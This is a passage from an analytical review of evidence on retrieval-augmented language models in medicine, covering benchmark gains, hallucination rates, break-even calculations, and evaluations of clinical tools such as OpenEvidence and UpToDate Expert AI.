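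MIRAGE's average also gives each of the five sets equal weight, so PubMedQA and BioASQ make up 40% of the average but only 15% of the questions. If every question counted equally, GPT-3.5's gain would shrink from 10.9 points to 5.5, and GPT-4's from 6.5 to 0.4. The 18% is therefore good evidence that retrieval helps a model answer questions about particular papers, but not that it helps with medical questions in general.

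### The same pattern with newer models

Li and Zhu ran a similar comparison in 2026 with MRAG-Bench, the benchmark from their *MRAG* paper, using eight passages per question. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's average on the same five sets from 80.2% to 85.2%. Most of the gain again came from PubMedQA, where its score rose from 57.2% to 78.3%. On the other four sets it gained about one point on average, with gains of 2.8 points on MedQA and 2.4 on BioASQ and losses of about half a point on each of the other two.

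Some of the benchmark's rows add little independent evidence. For the older medical models Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, 15 of the 20 scores are within a tenth of a point of those in MIRAGE, although Li and Zhu describe a different retriever and a quarter as many passages. Separate experiments would be unlikely to agree so closely.

MRAG-Bench also includes questions that need a written answer. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted its judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's usefulness rating from 932 to 1,271, a gap that corresponds to winning about 88% of comparisons, but its readability rating fell from 1,180 to 1,082. The paper's text describes an improvement in medical knowledge, but the published rating falls from 1,062 to 696. That column may be reversed, since it also rates GPT-3.5 above GPT-4o.

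The gain is clearer in a task that depends entirely on particular studies. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked seven models to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The models worked either from the title alone, reasoning step by step, or from the title and the abstracts of those earlier studies. Three language models, including one of the seven tested, scored the conclusions from 0 to 5. All seven models scored higher with the abstracts. Gemma 27B's score rose from 1.77 to 2.58, and Gemini Flash 2.5's rose from 2.90 to 3.16.

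The selection of the 81 papers favoured retrieval, because Ha and colleagues kept only those whose conclusion Gemini classified as inferable from the abstracts. When they reversed the findings in the abstracts, every model's score fell to about 1, well below its score without abstracts.

### One number for many studies

Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025) pooled studies comparing retrieval systems with baseline models on clinical tasks and found an overall odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53), as cited in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026).

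Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.35 gives odds of 2.03, or 67% correct. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 64% and 70%. With the same odds ratio, a model that starts at 90% would rise to only 92%.

The interval shows how precisely the researchers estimated the average effect, not how much the effect varies between systems. The effect can vary widely even within a single study. In MIRAGE, GPT-4's odds ratio was 3.7 on PubMedQA but 0.86 on MedMCQA, and a value below 1 means that retrieval made performance worse. The pooled studies also used different models, collections and tasks. Their average supports the claim that retrieval helped more often than not in published clinical tests, but a hospital could not use it to predict retrieval's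 effect on its own system. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a new system when it beats its baseline, which would raise the average.

### Five open models with little to gain

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) report the broadest comparison unfavourable to retrieval in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*. They tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten datasets. The retrievers were BM25, the simpler word-matching method TF-IDF, MedCPT, and a fusion of BM25 and MedCPT. Each searched four collections: 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, the 18 medical textbooks, posts from the public forum Yahoo Answers, and patients' questions with doctors' replies from the website HealthCareMagic. The model always received the top five documents.

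Seven of the datasets call for written answers, which the researchers scored mainly by ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest average gain was 1.2 points, for Llama-3.1-8B with PubMed. BioASQ was again the exception, rising from 21.7 to 27.4 with the same model and collection. On the other six datasets, most changes were below one point and many were negative.

Retrieval did worse on the exams. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU.

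| Model | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |

With retrieval, accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, and the largest gain was half a point. Nourbakhsh and colleagues write that the two large models stayed within one or two points of their baselines, but Llama-3.1-70B lost 2.8 points with textbooks and 4.1 with HealthCareMagic. On MedMCQA, every model lost accuracy with every collection. Its questions are short and mostly test a single fact, so if a model already knows that fact, a passage about a related one can't help and may mislead it.

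Retrieving from Yahoo Answers worked about as well as retrieving from the textbooks. If the models had been getting medical facts from the passages, public posts should have helped much less. The models probably answered mostly from parametric knowledge, and the passages were mainly a distraction.

Long prompts may be part of the problem for the smaller models. In a separate test with worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82.9% with one example to 10.1% with ten, a drop unrelated to the quality of any medical source. Mistral-7B's accuracy also declined with more than three retrieved documents, falling to 51.2% with 25, whereas Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B did best with 25 or more. The five-document setting therefore suited some models better than others.

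The study has other limits. A wrong dose in an otherwise correct sentence barely lowers the ROUGE-L score. The researchers tested none of the leading commercial models. They also did not rerank or filter the documents, or let a model search again.

The scores without retrieval are also surprisingly high. Llama-3.1-8B got 80.8% on MedMCQA, more than the 76.2% that Li and Zhu report for GPT-4o. On MedQA it got 83.8%, compared with 64.7% in the i-MedRAG experiments. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to outperform GPT-4o on medical questions under the same conditions, so the prompts, the sampled questions or the method of extracting answers probably differ. If whatever raised these scores helped less when the prompt included retrieved passages, retrieval would appear to reduce accuracy more than it does.

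### When retrieval breaks even

A short calculation shows how the same search can help one model and harm another. Let a be a model's accuracy without retrieval, g its accuracy when the passages are useful, and b its accuracy when they are useless. (These letters have nothing to do with the adoption rates in the earlier formula for conflicting passages.) If the passages are useful with probability u, accuracy with retrieval is

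$$u\,g+(1-u)\,b$$

Retrieval helps when this exceeds a. Subtracting b from both sides gives u(g − b) > a − b, and so

$$u>\frac{a-b}{g-b}$$

provided that g is larger than b. The numerator is the damage that useless passages do, and the denominator is the whole difference between useful and useless ones. The next table works through two invented models.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
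| Accuracy without retrieval (a) | 60% | 90% |
| With useful passages (g) | 90% | 95% |
| With useless passages (b) | 55% | 86% |
| Share of useful searches needed to break even | 14% | 44% |
| Accuracy if 40% of searches are useful | 69% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy if 80% of searches are useful | 83% | 93.2% |

To break even, the weak model needs a useful result from only one search in seven, because it has 30 points to gain and 5 to lose. The strong model has 5 to gain and 4 to lose. A search that succeeds 40% of the time therefore raises the weak model's accuracy by nine points and slightly lowers the strong one's. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, who found that conventional RAG lowered the score of the strongest of their nine models. Even a perfect search could add at most five points to the strong model's accuracy, so a small gain on an exam does not necessarily mean the retriever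 is poor.

Retrieving unhelpful passages can make a model less accurate than using no retrieval. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 74.3% of BioASQ's yes/no questions correctly without retrieval. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 61%, depending on the retriever, when they added passages from StatPearls, which rarely covers such research questions. It rose to 88.5% when they used BM25 to retrieve passages from PubMed instead.

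Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured something close to all three quantities. They picked 100 PubMedQA questions for which every retriever had found documents that a language model judged sufficient for an answer. They tested the models with these documents, then again with 20 unrelated ones mixed in. The table shows the results with BM25 and the break-even point they imply.

| Model | No retrieval | Relevant documents | With 20 unrelated ones added | Break-even |
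|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% | none |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% | none |

The two Qwen models did slightly worse with relevant documents than with none, so by these figures no search would be good enough to improve their accuracy. The break-even points are rough because each accuracy, measured on 100 questions, has a margin of error of nearly ten points, and because the last condition diluted good documents rather than replacing them.

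Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude from this test that the main obstacle is the models' weak use of evidence, though they acknowledge that they did not measure that use directly. Li and Zhu's results for Qwen2.5-72B, which both studies tested, give a reason for caution, because retrieval raised its PubMedQA score from 30.9% to 69.2%. Li and Zhu had the model reason first and then revise its answer using the documents, whereas Nourbakhsh and colleagues limited each response to 300 tokens. A model's ability to use a relevant abstract apparently depends a good deal on the prompt and the settings.

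The formula also shows how much a filter could help. If a system discarded every useless passage, it would answer the affected questions as it does without retrieval, so b would equal a and the break-even point would be zero. Real filters also discard some useful passages, which lowers u. Anyone estimating b for their own system should compare the same questions with and without the useless passages, because questions for which the search finds nothing useful tend to be harder to begin with.

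### Counting hallucinations in cancer information

Exam accuracy is only an indirect measure of hallucination. Some studies instead count false statements in written answers, and most of these use small document collections on the subject of the questions for retrieval.

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, built six chatbots for cancer patients in Japan. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the website of the National Cancer Center's information service, the top ten Google results, or no sources, and instructed all six chatbots to admit when they did not know. Of the 62 questions, 31 concerned topics that the website covers. The other 31 concerned topics that people had raised on a public forum but that the website does not cover. A clinician on the team classified the responses and consulted a senior colleague about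 ambiguous ones. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, unsupported claims or errors that could cause medical harm.

| Chatbot | Covered topics: answered | Of these, hallucinated | Other topics: answered | Of these, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cancer website | 22 of 31 | 0 | 0 of 31 | – |
| GPT-3.5, cancer website | 30 of 31 | 2 | 0 of 31 | – |
| GPT-4, Google | 14 of 31 | 2 | 16 of 31 | 6 |
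| GPT-3.5, Google | 28 of 31 | 3 | 22 of 31 | 11 |

Without retrieval, both models answered every question, and about 39% of their answers contained a hallucination. With retrieval from the cancer website, 2 of 52 answers (4%) contained one.

The published hallucination rates make the Google versions look better than they were because Nishisako and colleagues divide by all the questions asked, including those the chatbots declined. For topics outside the website, this gives 19% and 35%. As a share of the answers given, the rates are 38% and 50%, no better than the overall rate without retrieval. On these topics, web search made the chatbots decline more often but did not make their answers more reliable. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google chatbots named turkey tail, as GPT-4 did without retrieval, although there is no good evidence for this claim.

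Declining to answer is often the right response, such as when the model would otherwise give a patient the name of a hospital that doesn't exist. But models also decline questions that their sources cover. GPT-4 with the cancer website declined 9 of the 31 questions that the website covers, and it answered only 22 of all 62 questions.

Retrieval can improve patient information in ways other than reducing hallucination. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* reports that retrieval raised overall quality scores mainly because the answers attributed their sources better. A reader who sees only the total score could mistake the increase for an improvement in the medical content.

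### One guideline, five models

Vollmer and colleagues made the most careful of these comparisons. They wrote 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cancer and had five models answer them with and without access to it. The search combined BM25 with dense retrieval, reranked the results and gave the model five passages. It found the right part of the guideline for 92% of questions. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the models tested, compared each answer with a reference answer, without information on whether the guideline had been available. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and marked any claim that was invented or that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

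| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Hallucination without | Hallucination with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

With retrieval, the average share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 42% to 4% across the models. Accuracy rose clearly in the three weaker models. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were too small to rule out chance, partly because these models had less room to improve on a five-point scale. Retrieval may therefore remove most of the false details from a strong model's answers even if it does little to improve their average quality.

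The starting hallucination rate of 42% applies to this set of questions, not to these models in general. A third of the questions asked how strongly the guideline recommends something or what level of evidence supports it. A model without the guideline has to guess that grade, and a wrong guess counts as a hallucination. Answers written with the guideline were also shorter (264 words on average instead of 484), so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The reduction in hallucinations remained large after the researchers adjusted for length.

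The researchers removed citations from the answers so that three surgeons could rate them without knowing which had used the guideline. But when asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time. Their ratings may therefore reflect what they expected of retrieval, and the automated judge may share that bias because the researchers had validated it against the same surgeons.

Hallucination rates also depended heavily on how they were counted. In an earlier round, human reviewers found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, compared with 36% in the later assessment by the judge. In the same earlier round, a version of GPT-5 with the guideline hallucinated in 7.3% of its answers, more than Mistral without it. Vollmer and colleagues treat the later figures as replacing the earlier ones. Their main result held on new questions scored by the same judge.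 Hallucinations fell from 32% to 1% on 25 further questions about the guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a second guideline, on a jaw disease.

### Search or reading as the weak point

*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

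| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no retrieval | 20.0% | 47.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, with retrieval | 57.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with retrieval | 70.6% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

Retrieval nearly tripled GPT-4o mini's share of correct answers and more than halved its share of wrong ones. The researchers tested no other model without retrieval, so the gain for stronger models is unknown. Answers also counted as wrong if they missed the question or left out something critical, so the drop does not measure hallucination alone.

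One of the researchers traced the causes of the 50 wrong answers from the four retrieval systems. In 40 cases, the search did not supply what the model needed. For instance, it returned passages on inserting a stent when the question was about surgery on the artery, or a table that became unreadable when the software extracted the text. In eight cases, the model misread an adequate passage, for example by getting the age limit wrong for an operation that relieves pressure on the brain. In the other two, the question was too vague.

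This seems to contradict Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who blame the models rather than the search, but differences between the tasks could explain it. A guideline states its recommendations outright, so a model given the right paragraph has little left to work out. With a PubMedQA abstract, the model has to infer "yes", "no" or "maybe" from the reported results, and an exam question may require a diagnosis before any passage becomes relevant. For a guideline assistant, a developer should probably work on the search first. Vach and colleagues found that BM25 put the right passage in the top five for 82.0% of test questions, compared with 74.7% for the OpenAI encoder their system used. However, a language model wrote each question from the passage to be retrieved, which favours a word-matching method like BM25.

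### What most evaluations leave unmeasured

Most studies do not measure the search separately from the answer, which is necessary to determine why retrieval helped or failed. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care, published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026.

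| What the study evaluated | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the retrieved evidence, apart from the answer | 47 | 30% |
| Safety, as a formal outcome | 45 | 29% |
| Whether the retrieved evidence supports the answer | 41 | 26% |
| Whether the citations are correct | 12 | 8% |
| Handling of conflicting evidence | 9 | 6% |

70% of the studies don't estimate how often the search is useful, which is a term in the break-even formula. If such a study finds no gain, a reader can't tell whether to replace the retriever, the collection or the model, and if it finds a large gain, some of it may come from the prompt. Based on the figures for supporting evidence and citations, most studies measure whether answers are correct but not whether they are faithful.

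The true shares could be even lower, because the reviewers searched for terms such as "hallucination", "benchmarking" and "faithfulness", which favours studies that took evaluation seriously. They also did not record how many studies included a no-retrieval baseline, which every comparison in this section requires.

Studies often lack basic safeguards in how they measure results. People rated the answers in 94 studies, but only 26 of these reported how well the raters agreed. Another language model judged the answers in 41 studies, and only 15 of these described any step to control its biases. Vollmer and colleagues discovered that the blinding in their study had failed only because they had planned a check for it.

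Nearly nine in ten of the studies were entirely offline, with no clinician or patient using the system in real or simulated work. Seventeen included a trial with users, two were prospective clinical studies, and three followed a system in routine use.

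## Retrieval tools in clinical use

Hundreds of thousands of clinicians already use medical retrieval systems, but most evaluations of these systems do not study clinicians at work. Almanac, an early research system that Zakka, Shad and colleagues described in *NEJM AI* in 2024, searched medical sources before answering a clinical question. Physicians rated its answers as more factual and more complete than those of ordinary chatbots.

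OpenEvidence, a commercial tool launched in 2023, works on the same principle. A clinician types a question, with any relevant patient details, and gets a written answer with references. Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, list the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet* among the tool's partners. It is free to licensed US clinicians, and according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), advertising by drug and device companies pays for it.

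UpToDate Expert AI adds a chatbot to UpToDate, the reference site whose drug-dose pages supplied the questions for ClashEval. The Miami Herald names several other competitors, including Doximity, Abridge and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians.

### What clinicians ask

In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published the first large study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence, in *JAMA*. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) gives the study's main figures. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions, an average of roughly 285 each. The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

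The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by purpose. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment. Exam-style tests, which many evaluations rely on, are therefore a poor match for what clinicians ask. The answer to a treatment question often depends on a dose, a contraindication or the latest edition of a guideline, and a tool that is good at diagnosis can still get these wrong.

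Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of physicians' questions fell outside their own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. A cardiologist who asks about a skin disease is less likely than a dermatologist to notice a wrong answer. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers.

The study did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether they changed patients' care. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. According to Iamedicale.org's *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial accompanying the study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted the source properly or that the source applies to the patient.

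### General models against clinical tools

The best-known independent test of these products, reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general-purpose models. The general-purpose models did better both on 500 exam questions from MedQA and on 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians.

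*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026 with newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and a third test. This test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal GPT chatbot during routine care. The researchers added a sixth system, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

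Three physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and marked whether it contained harmful content or a hallucination. This gave 300 assessments per system. The results are in the journal's *Peer Review File*.

| System | Average score (1–4) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
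| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

The first three systems scored significantly higher than the last three, with no significant differences within either group. Each of the 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical tools.

All six systems could look things up, because the researchers had switched on web search for the general models. The results are therefore evidence about which product gives better answers, but they don't show how much retrieval contributed to any of them. Google's AI Overview scored about the same as the two specialised medical tools, although it isn't one itself. The difference in scores may have less to do with medical specialisation than with the underlying models, or with how briefly each product answers.

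The systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged harmful content (p = 0.55) or hallucinations (p = 0.42). With 100 questions, the test could have missed a moderate difference in rare errors. The results provide no evidence that the clinical tools hallucinated more or less than general models with search.

Much of OpenEvidence's deficit came from clarity, where it averaged 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. The researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

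UpToDate's score depends on how the physicians treated refusals. If they had given every refusal the lowest mark, the questions it answered would average about 3.7, level with Gemini's score. They probably marked refusals less harshly, so 3.7 is an upper limit. A clinician may reasonably prefer a tool that declines when its sources don't cover the question, but these scores would not reflect that preference.

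Physicians agreed poorly on how to rate individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 to 0.20, not far above chance. 89% to 95% of their scores were within one point of each other, but that is easy to achieve on a four-point scale. Averages over 300 assessments can still rank systems reliably, but a single rating is weak evidence of an answer's quality.

### The reviewers' objections

One of the journal's anonymous reviewers called the first version circular because OpenAI had developed HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first. In response, the researchers added the physician ratings and replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduces OpenAI's influence, but as the reviewer pointed out in the second round, all three graders were also among the models being tested. The reviewer wanted the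 physicians' ratings treated as the main evidence, which seems right.

The reviewers also worried that the general models had been trained on the test questions, since MedQA and HealthBench are public. But the general models again scored higher than the clinical tools on the hospital questions, which had never been public. Training on the test questions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

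A complaint that was harder to answer was that the researchers had accessed the two kinds of tool differently. They queried the general models through an API, a connection that lets one program query another and control its settings. They typed questions to the clinical tools into a web browser, where hidden instructions and length limits may shape the answer. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API. The reviewer accepted that they had no choice, but suggested matching the answers for length or format.

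The physician ratings may also reflect a system's style, since hiding its name does not hide its style. In Vollmer and colleagues' study of a German cancer guideline, surgeons could nearly always tell which answers had used retrieval. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi argues that an overall rating favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

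The second-round review also noted that the study did not compare cost, speed or citation quality. The lack of data on citation quality is a serious gap for retrieval tools, because a clinician who uses OpenEvidence to find the relevant trial may care more about whether the reference supports the claim than about how well the paragraph reads.

The choice of questions may also have helped the general models. The questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT chatbot, and people may ask a chatbot different questions than they would ask a medical search tool.

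### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology. According to Spichak, the company alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked it for API access to power an in-house medical AI and had been refused before the paper appeared. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests in accordance with institutional and journal policies.

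Even if true, the allegation would justify closer scrutiny of the methods but would not be evidence that the scores are wrong. OpenEvidence also has a stake in the outcome.

UpToDate objected that other researchers could not reproduce the sample and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The study team had released its scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set. Publishing the full set would let outsiders check the ratings but would also let future models train on the questions. The objection about the reference standard is fair, because physicians judged the answers by their own knowledge, without agreed correct answers.

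A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed general models. None of its authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Neither this preprint nor the earlier study is conclusive on its own.

Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence released three new models in September 2026 and that another, called Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA. The June ranking may therefore not hold for the current version. A perfect score means that MedQA can no longer separate the strongest systems.

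### A test where the clinical tools did better

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result by scoring the actions a system recommends for a patient. Its benchmark has 100 cases in ten specialties, based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice. It also has 1,000 variants that change details without changing the right advice.

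For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). A system makes an error of commission if it recommends an action that should not be taken, and an error of omission if it omits one that should be taken. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next infusion more slowly, with other drugs to prevent a reaction. Current guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction that severe.

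The 2026 revision of the study tested 20 general models and four widely used clinical tools with retrieval. Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have caused potentially severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, which hallucination checks do not detect.

As a group, the clinical tools also beat the four best general models on an overall score that combined both kinds of error, and their performance fell less when irrelevant details of a case changed. Retrieval may be part of the reason, but the tools also come with their companies' own instructions for giving medical advice. When the researchers added a prompt asking for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because their built-in instructions already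 covered completeness.

The conflict with the *Nature Medicine* study may come partly from how each team accessed the tools. Several companies gave the NOHARM researchers API access. The researchers also tested products by hand on the 100 original cases, and every product tested both ways did worse by hand than through the API. The manual tests were done somewhat earlier, so updates could explain some of the difference. Even so, the results give some support to the reviewer who doubted that browser and API results are comparable.

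The tasks also differ. NOHARM scores answers on whether the plan is complete and not on style, while clarity counted for a quarter of the marks in the hospital test. A language model graded the NOHARM answers, although it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The two studies suggest that neither type of product has a clear general advantage, and that the ranking depends on the task, the version and the means of access.

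### Smaller studies and particular errors

There is little evidence on most individual tools. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found only eleven peer-reviewed evaluations of OpenEvidence up to January 2026, and their designs varied.

In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, who also wrote the paper, searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave lower marks for comprehensiveness (73%). Answers matched management guidelines better for searches made in the United States than for those made elsewhere, which matters to clinicians in other countries, where guidelines and available drugs may differ.

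*Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models' Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with seven tools for searching the research literature: Undermind, Consensus, SciSpace, Elicit, MediSearch, EvidenceHunt and Scite.

1. ChatGPT wrote twelve questions about treatment, causes and prognosis.
2. Each tool answered all twelve.
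3. ChatGPT listed the key medical concepts that appeared in any of the eight answers to a question.
4. The researchers sorted these into "must-have" and "nice-to-have" concepts, consulting information scientists, and counted how many each tool had covered.

The tools did not differ significantly in their coverage of must-have concepts (p = 0.95) or nice-to-have ones (p = 0.16), and none consistently covered everything. Twelve questions are too few to show that the tools are equally good. Because the list of concepts came from the tools' own answers, it left out anything that all eight missed, so true completeness is probably lower than the measured coverage. The study also measured whether a tool mentioned a concept, not whether it got the facts right.

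UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found errors in OpenEvidence's dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply.

These cases show that such errors happen, but not how often. The second is particularly hard to catch, because the cited study exists and the summary may be faithful to it. A clinician would have to open the paper and compare its patients with their own. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools alongside other resources, which is easy for a dose because a clinician can quickly check the official drug label.

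### An assistant for hospital records

Some tools search the patient's record instead of the literature. One of these is IP Insights, made by the electronic health record software company Epic. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it across a seven-hospital health system in a preprint posted in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results for 706 summaries that the tool generated during 445 patient encounters.

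The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single facts and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in 671 summaries as hallucinations, or on average about seven of the roughly 60 facts in each summary.

The figure of about 12% is best read as a rough estimate because it depends on the accuracy of one automated detector. In a test on five summaries containing 295 facts, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the facts. If the same rate held throughout, the true share of hallucinations would be between nearly 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, and nearly 15%, if every disagreement was a miss. Even the lower figure would mean about five false facts per summary. However, five summaries are a small basis for either figure, and the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues found that about half of the claims their checker flagged were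 not errors.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. A low share is not an error in itself, though Yesil Science calls it cherry-picking, because notes in a long record repeat one another and many have no bearing on the current problem. It is a problem if the unread notes contained something important, such as an allergy. The tool's inconsistency is more clearly a problem. When the researchers had it write 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so what a doctor learns about a patient may depend on which version appears.

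In a survey of clinicians, 97.8% found a retrieval tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little checking. Checking everything uses up much of the time the tool saves, and only 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient.

### The FDA's expectation of independent review

US law gives developers a reason to show their sources. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not legally a medical device if it meets four conditions, so the FDA does not review it before sale. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. FDA guidance asks developers to explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what evidence it uses and what its limits are. Software for urgent decisions generally fails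 this condition because the clinician has no time to review the basis. Retrieval suits the condition well because clinicians can open the cited guideline. But a clinician can't tell from the citations whether the retriever missed a newer edition, and the review is hardest for questions outside the clinician's field.

### Effects on decisions and patients

The strongest evidence on decisions is a randomised experiment that formed part of NOHARM. The researchers recruited 101 US physicians in general fields such as internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six of the cases, two under each of three conditions:

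- conventional resources, including web searches and reference sites, but no AI tools
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resource they liked, including commercial clinical tools

The same rubric and automated grader scored their 606 plans. Physicians wrote better plans in both AI conditions than with conventional resources, but the gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models alone.

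One reason is that physicians' final plans often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Physicians sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. If they had added all of the model's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did. The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that the model had missed.

This experiment can't establish how retrieval affects decisions, because the assigned tool was a general model and the free-choice condition mixed many resources. OpenEvidence announced in a press release that physicians in the study had chosen its tool more often than all other AI chatbots combined. Only some of the tools that physicians chose were associated with better plans, and physicians who pick a particular tool may differ from those who don't. The experiment also used written cases, so no patient received the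 recommended care.

Evidence from actual patient care is even scarcer. Only a handful of the 157 health-care retrieval studies in the review described earlier took place in that setting. Ghassemi told Spichak there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improve patient outcomes.

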